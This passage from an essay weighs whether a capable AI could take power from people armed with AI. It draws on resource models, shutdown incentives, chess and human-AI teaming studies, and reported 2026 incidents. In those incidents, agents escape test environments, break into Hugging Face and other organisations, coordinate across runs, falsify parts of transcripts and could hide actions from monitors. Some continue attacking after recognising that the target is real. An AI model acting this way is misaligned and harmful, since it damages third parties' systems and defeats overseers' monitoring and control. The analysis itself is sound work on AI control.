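For example, suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly, so that $f(s) = 100$. If $c(y) = 100y^2$, the AI does best by stopping at a strength of 0.5, where it takes 50 units, uses up 25 and keeps 25. If $c(y)$ falls to $40y^2$, it takes all 100, uses up 40 and keeps 60. Gans's model has no separate term for cognitive capability, but a more capable system could presumably gain the same strength using fewer resources. A moderate improvement in capability could then lead a system to take all 100 units instead of 50.

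The AI also has to use resources it has already gained for each step, so Gans's takeover requires a first step that uses none. Suppose instead that $c(y) = 5 + 40y^2$. Taking everything would leave a net gain of 55, but a system with nothing cannot supply the first 5. If someone gives it 6 units, it can take all the rest. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose an AI would get its first resources by persuading people or trading with them. Current agents don't have to, because developers supply them with processors and tools before they begin.

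Gans then argues that an AI might choose not to seek power even if power would help it achieve its goal. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialised AI systems, and that to gain power it would have to build one that specialises in gaining power. Once switched on, this specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take the paperclip AI's resources too. A sufficiently intelligent paperclip AI would foresee this and leave the specialist switched off, for the same reason that people worry about building the paperclip AI. It could still build research specialists, which have no power, and would get its materials by voluntary trade.

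This argument depends heavily on the assumption about specialists. Gans says that if an AI can improve itself and keep its original goals, the takeover becomes possible again. The argument also assumes that the AI foresees the danger, and a less careful one might switch the specialist on anyway.

The jungle model leaves out things that would help people, since it assumes that weak people can't join forces and that the AI never has to defend what it has taken. Real owners can warn one another and take their servers back, so an AI would have to keep using resources to hold on to what it had gained.

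### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Together they reached some milestones that none could have reached alone.

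OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials. They had already got into OpenAI's own research systems. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

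The hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face gained nothing lasting from it, and their scores did not improve. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI says most of them had no need to break in because they already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got it.

A system with a longer-term aim might not have failed as these agents did, since the same servers and credentials could have served many purposes. But the agents' success in breaking in doesn't show how they would have used the access. They were also running without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, it found that attacks on infrastructure could become over 100 times less common.

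After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected to the internet.

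In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models were trying to find a piece of hidden information, as the test required.

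Two details are relevant to the argument about ownership. None of these break-ins required the models to find a complex flaw, so weak defences contributed at least as much as exceptional capability. Mythos 5 also tried and failed to obtain money for a service it needed, but it managed with a free one, so its lack of resources only slowed it down.

Other incidents were smaller. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got past controls on a website for Australian Medicare statistics and opened non-public files, though no patient records were found among them. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that agents found developer keys for US Department of Education data but collected only public information. Agents also took public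 information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being told to.

In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic found a far lower rate, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because an unsanctioned action in a test need not involve anyone's real systems.

### How long discovery took

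Nobody can withdraw access they don't know about. In the main incidents, the time between the first access and its discovery ranged from days to months:

| What the agents reached | First access | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's internal systems | 11 July | Hugging Face noticed in the week of 13 July | 2–5 days |
| The internet, from OpenAI's test environments | 26 May | A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate | 54 days |
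| Files on the Medicare statistics portal | June | OpenAI learned of it in August | 1–3 months |
| Three organisations, during Anthropic's tests | April, in the earliest case | Anthropic found all three by 24 July | 3–4 months |

Hugging Face was quickest, which it credits to an AI system that sorts its security alerts. It then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually have taken days. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing until then. The Australian government didn't hear about the Medicare files until September.

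The delay at OpenAI was only partly a failure of detection. One of its teams had seen agents using the internet and leaving messages in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how important this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made this judgement in hindsight, after using what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

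Records can also mislead the people checking them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Its investigation also had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, and allowed OpenAI to remove confidential information from the report. They said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

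Manifold Security, an AI security company, collected a larger set of 59 public reports of agents doing harm that their operators had not intended, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Discovery must have come sooner, because companies usually investigate before they publish.

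All these figures come from incidents that somebody eventually found and reported. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Only some of these cases are public. In several cases the victims depended on the developer to tell them, which someone deliberately using agents to attack would have no reason to do. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an agent that tried to get cloud credentials from Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks obtained credentials from two other companies.

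### What stopped the agents

Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It isn't clear how much this helped end the attack, because many of the agents' runs had already ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Between 13 and 19 July, other agents got further into OpenAI's own network and took control of a group of research computers. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its servers, but only OpenAI could stop them, since it was running them. OpenAI began to do so on 19 July.

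An earlier attempt to withdraw access had failed. After the outage in early July, OpenAI removed the credentials that agents had obtained and rebuilt the internal service they were misusing. It finished this work on 8 July, but agents regained internet access the same day. Closing one route did little while thousands of agents had the time and ability to look for another.

In Anthropic's tests, nobody intervened during the break-ins. A public software registry automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, by which time it had already run on 15 systems. An experimental model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. The older Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the company it was attacking was real, and continued anyway. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better, though three incidents under different conditions can't establish a trend.

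These cases were a fairly easy test of shutdown, because the developers controlled the computers the agents ran on. Sienicki and Sienicki list three reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough: the system may run in many places, people may depend on it, and people may not notice that it needs to be turned off. Only the third caused much trouble in 2026. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of the company's control. A copy running elsewhere would be harder to stop, though it would still need people to keep its hardware working.

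Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside its developer's control. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. Attackers can do the same, so a provider that refuses dangerous requests may hinder the victim more than the attacker.

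### Whether a system would accept shutdown

A capable system might also try to prevent its own shutdown. Gans discusses a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI has a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose it is trying to help someone but is unsure whether its plan is good. It gives a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to that person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of

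$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If the person knows which is true and can switch the system off when the plan is bad, the expected value rises to

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The AI therefore does better by letting the person decide. But as Gans points out, this works because the AI and the person have the same interests. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any more once people switch it off, so their better judgement about human welfare gives it no reason to let them switch it off.

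The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit either case neatly. The agents had no overall plan to stay in operation, but they bypassed restrictions that interfered with their tasks. A system with no general desire for power could resist shutdown for the same reason, if being switched off would stop it from finishing a task.

### Pauses and their costs

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code. It then halted some training for two weeks. Fortune reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, although smaller training runs continued. Anthropic also halted training temporarily, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), but this AI-generated summary gives few details.

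A second pause at OpenAI followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

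The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. But OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

These decisions show that a company can withdraw computing power from its most valuable models, and will sometimes do so voluntarily. OpenAI described the security work as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also told Condon that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

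But the pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI's customers could go on using its products. The company was giving up research time, which is easier than switching off a system that hospitals or banks rely on. Suppose a pause costs $C$ and would prevent damage of $D$ if an alarm is real. If $p$ is the probability that it is real, pausing is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C}{D}$$

Suppose pausing a system costs \$1 million and would prevent \$50 million of damage if an alarm is real. The operator should then pause it whenever the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. If so many customers depend on the system that a pause costs \$40 million, the threshold rises to 80%. An operator able to shut the system down could therefore leave it running even when an alarm is probably real.

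Operators can make that less likely by deciding in advance how to respond to alerts. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants monitoring systems to shut down severe cases automatically. Both measures depend on the monitors detecting what agents do. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that their review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

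## AI acting alone against people who use AI

Hugging Face used AI to detect the agents that had broken into its servers and to work out what they had done. People who want to stop an AI system will usually have AI of their own, as well as most of the money, machinery and computers, and the backing of courts and police. To assess the strong claim, we must ask whether a very capable system could overcome all of this.

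### Two firms

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive, with AI systems as engineers and advisers. The other is run and staffed entirely by AI systems. They assume that AI will far outperform people in many fields, and that someone may build a system with long-term goals of its own, but they still doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage.

A system trying to take control would have to be stronger than future people, who will have AI tools that today's people lack. Most of these tools could have short-term goals, meaning they produce something people can judge on its merits, such as a bridge design or software. For the all-AI firm to dominate, systems with long-term goals would have to be far more useful than such tools in several key domains. Barak and Edelman doubt this, partly because they expect extra thinking to help little with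 long-range planning. They also think engineers may extract the useful parts of a long-term system and build them into tools. The chess program Stockfish, for example, borrowed ideas from AlphaZero and later beat programs trained like AlphaZero.

In the comments on their essay, one reader objected that engineers and scientists make long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it wasn't obvious that his plan would work until Grigori Perelman completed it. Many chief executives worry mainly about the next quarter. Another reader objected that an AI system needs only one brilliant long-range plan, so it isn't enough to show that such plans usually bring little advantage. Both objections are fair, though the brilliant plan would still have to succeed against any opponents who noticed it and responded.

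Narayanan's lecture in AI as Normal Technology adds a reason to expect people to keep up with AI acting alone. People today have no better brains than ancient people did, but would seem superintelligent to them because of their greater knowledge and better tools. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable. Narayanan describes a race between people with AI and AI acting alone. He thinks people can win it, but that this depends on laws and politics that stop companies from letting AI act alone in dangerous ways.

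### How far capability makes up for resources

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a side's strength in a conflict depends on its capability $C$ and its resources $R$:

$$S = C^{\alpha} R^{1-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on capability. Suppose an AI system has 100 times the capability of its human opponents but only a thousandth of their resources. Its strength as a multiple of theirs is

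$$100^{\alpha} \times 0.001^{1-\alpha} = 10^{5\alpha - 3}$$

At $\alpha = 0.3$, an AI system acting alone has about 3% of the strength of people who use AI. The two sides are equal at $\alpha = 0.6$, and at $\alpha = 0.7$ the system is about three times as strong.

If the opponents use AI as well, the system's lead in capability shrinks:

| System's lead in capability | Relative strength at α = 0.3 | Relative strength at α = 0.7 | α needed for equality |
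|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.03 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| 10 times | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 times | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.91 |

At $\alpha = 0.7$, the system would beat people without AI but lose to people whose AI brought them within a factor of ten of it.

Nobody has measured $\alpha$, and it may not have a single value. It would be close to 1 in a chess match, where both players start with the same pieces, and much lower in a siege. No such contest between AI and people has taken place, and no agreed scale exists on which one side could be "100 times" as capable as another. Resources and capability are hard to separate, because a side with a thousand times as many processors can run more copies of its AI or train a better one.

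The formula also assumes that enough capability can make up for any shortage of resources. It is a special case of the earlier formula for combining cognition with physical inputs, where $\rho = 0$. With $\rho = -1$ and equal weights, a system with a thousandth of its opponents' resources would have at most 0.2% of their strength, however capable it became.

### What people add to a chess engine

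Narayanan's argument holds only if people get most of the benefit of their AI. Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing as a team. In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could use any computer help they liked. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs with three computers won it, defeating teams of strong grandmasters. The amateurs had American ratings of 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually rated above 2500. Former world champion Garry Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill at guiding their computers to look deeply into the right positions, in a passage quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*. He adds that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess.

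This advantage did not last. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that no major tournament of this kind seems to have been held since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the engines no longer needed the people. In the earlier tournaments, people often contributed by choosing between engines that recommended different moves. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a program now makes that choice.

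In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) simulated teams of a person and a chess engine by pairing Leela, a very strong engine, with Maia, a program that imitates human players. Although Leela was far stronger overall, the pair could in principle gain a lot by using each player where it was better. Human moves may therefore still contain something useful that an engine lacks. But a network that learned by trial and error which player to follow chose between them better than a chess expert did.

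Strong correspondence chess tournaments now regularly end without a single win. Players have days for each move and may use engines, so both sides have excellent AI. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He used to win by finding strong moves that the engines of the time had missed. In the championship final, he finished with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

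An engine playing an unaided champion gets a very different result. TechSpot puts Stockfish's rating nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. In the rating system chess players use, a player who leads by $D$ points has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

With $D = 800$ this is 0.99, though ratings of engines and people are only roughly comparable. An engine would therefore beat Carlsen easily, but Carlsen with a similar engine would probably draw nearly every game against it. Chess supports Narayanan's view in that access to AI protects a person from defeat, but undermines it in that the person contributes almost nothing to the result.

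Applying this to other conflicts would be risky. Chess gives both sides equal resources and complete information, and good play by both leads to a draw. A defender of computer networks has no such guarantee, because one overlooked flaw may let an attacker in.

### What people add in other tasks

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026 the same researchers published an automated update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers on generative AI. Both report differences in standard deviations:

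| Comparison | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helps people, but on average whichever of the two was better at the task did better alone than they did together. The two analyses agree on this, although they share almost no studies. However, results varied widely between experiments, and fewer than a tenth of the update's comparisons included AI alone. AI agents also searched for and read the papers for the update, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

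The 2024 analysis found that the effect depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. As AI improves, more tasks will move into the second group.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI. They cite experiments by Ángel Cabrera and others that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people using the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people using the AI 90%.

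We can estimate how well people chose between their own answers and the AI's. If $h$ and $m$ are the accuracies of the person and the machine, and their errors are independent, the combination's accuracy is

$$hm + q\,[h(1-m) + m(1-h)]$$

where $q$ is how often the person picks the right answer when only one of the two is right. For hotel reviews, an accuracy of 69% requires $q$ to be about 0.60, and always trusting the AI would have given 0.69. For birds, $q$ comes out at 0.86, whereas people who always trusted themselves would have managed only 0.61. Real errors are probably correlated, so these are rough estimates, but they fit the researchers' explanation.

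More recent experiments also found little benefit from adding people. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined human and AI judgements and got 69.3% right, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so always choosing correctly between them would have given 77.8%. Passing questions to people when the AI was unsure helped very little, because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

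Organising the work better might help people and AI reach more of that potential. In the October update, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was an exploratory result that can't show cause and effect. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 result and found that participants in most of them never found out whether their decisions had been right. There was tentative evidence of better results in the studies that gave this feedback. A radiologist who learned the outcome of every case could learn when to trust the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its opinion as independent of their own.

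These studies don't show that the firm with a human chief executive would lose. Its managers can leave the engineering to their AI engineers, and if they do, it will be as good as the other firm's. The experiments measure how much worse the results are when people interfere in decisions that AI makes better. People may accept worse results to keep control, and they can limit the loss by interfering only in a few important decisions. But leaving the rest to AI is safe only if they can trust it or check its work.

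### Checking and finding

Barak and Edelman argue that people will be able to check much of what they could not have found themselves. Someone who divides 8,051 by each prime number in turn needs 23 divisions to discover that it equals 83 × 97, but one multiplication is enough to check the answer. Similarly, an engineer might confirm that a proposed bridge can carry its load without being able to design it. Barak and Edelman also hope that AI will help people write software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, which would make break-ins harder for any attacker.

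The gap in difficulty between checking a solution and finding one is largest when there is an agreed test of success. A new corporate strategy has no such test, and people may have to wait years for the results. Tests can also miss problems that nobody anticipated. It is fairly easy to confirm that a payroll program pays everyone the right amount, but much harder to confirm that it never does anything else, such as sending the staff's bank details to a stranger.

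In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied how well people check AI, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to overseeing AI. People and AI made different mistakes often enough that combining their judgements could be useful. But people with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose, presumably because they accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong. On average, the methods they tried for combining judgements improved little on the better of the two sources.

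That result is worrying for anyone who relies on people to catch a dishonest system. An AI that deliberately hid a flaw would choose one that people were likely to miss, whereas ordinary mistakes also turn up in obvious places.

### Whether the people's AI is on their side

The AI Futures Project warns that people may not be able to rely on their own AI to work for them, which we have assumed so far. In ordinary computer security, people don't worry that their own tools, such as spam filters, will deliberately work against them. An intelligence agency, however good its passwords are, has to worry that some of its employees work for the enemy. The group thinks that defending against a superintelligent system would be more like the agency's problem. It sees monitoring and restrictions as useful while AI is near the human level, mainly because they give people time to find something better.

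The formula for strength implies that a system's advantage could depend heavily on whether its opponents' AI keeps helping them. At $\alpha = 0.7$, a system with twice its opponents' capability and a thousandth of their resources has 0.20 times their strength. If their AI merely stopped helping them, the system's capability lead might return to 100 times, which would give it 3.2 times their strength. It would have even more if their AI changed sides and brought some of their computers with it.

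AI systems don't have to share a long-term plan to cooperate against their operators' wishes, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed. But one system's disloyalty doesn't mean that others would join it. People can also use AI from several developers, or give different systems only short, separate tasks. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they all miss the same 10%. If the monitors are cooperating with the attacker, adding more doesn't help.

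### Copies and committees

The firm with a human chief executive might still be slower. Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, argues that people overlook the advantages AI systems would have as a group. A company could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that had worked well together. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace every middle manager and review every product. A central system could collect what all the copies had learned. Patel gives a 25% chance that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

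Both firms could have many of these advantages, since a human chief executive can also employ a million copies of an engineer. But a human executive sees only summaries of what a huge company does, while Patel's AI executive could follow all of it, given enough processors. Patel also expects the AI executive's copies to pursue the company's aims without the private interests that divide human managers. That is less certain, because copies working on different tasks may pursue those tasks at the company's expense.

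Suppose AI does a firm's work 100 times as fast as people can, but people keep 2% of the work, such as approving major decisions, and do it at their old speed. The time needed falls to

$$0.02 + \frac{0.98}{100} \approx 0.03$$

of what it was, so the firm works about 34 times as fast as before. A firm without people would be three times as fast again. If people kept 10% of the work, the all-AI firm would be about 11 times as fast as theirs.

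Such a lead could be decisive in trading shares or defending a network, where waiting for a committee to meet may take too long. It would matter much less in developing drugs, because both firms would still have to wait for clinical trials. People can also make some decisions in advance by setting rules for when a system may act without asking.

### Winning by ordinary competition

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on intelligence and power, Patel predicts that automated firms will beat everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", with no single AI system outthinking the world. He compares this with Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but gained no power from it and died poor. Having many people like Trevithick still helped Britain build an empire.

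One Dwarkesh Podcast reader replied that outcompeting and outthinking are much the same. Amazon, for example, beats its rivals partly because the organisation as a whole thinks harder about supply chains. Better thinking does help, but a firm can also win because it has more warehouses or cheaper loans. Patel's route still differs importantly from a takeover, since customers, suppliers and banks deal with the firm willingly.

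Competition could also reduce people's initial advantage in resources. Suppose an automated firm has a thousandth of its rival's resources. If it doubles in size each year while the rival grows by 10%, it catches up in under 12 years. If it grows by only 30% a year, catching up takes about 41 years. The rival could delay this by buying the same AI, and governments could tax or restrict automated firms.

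Fortune (2026) reports another objection, from the economist Alex Imas. If nobody has a job, he says, nobody has money to buy what the automated firms make. This could limit how large such an economy grows, or force governments to share out its income. But it wouldn't protect firms that employ people, because an automated firm can take their customers even while total sales are falling.

Rivals are more likely to respond by imitation. If firms that insist on human oversight fall behind, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the human-run firm in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment could turn into the AI-run one without anyone deciding it should. Narayanan thinks that companies owned and run by AI would be a disaster for democracy and human dignity even if the AI meant well, and that governments should prevent them.

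In the firms Patel describes, people would still own the shares and collect the profits. He warns that the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know almost nothing. The shareholders could vote to replace the managers, but would have to judge them largely from reports the managers had written.
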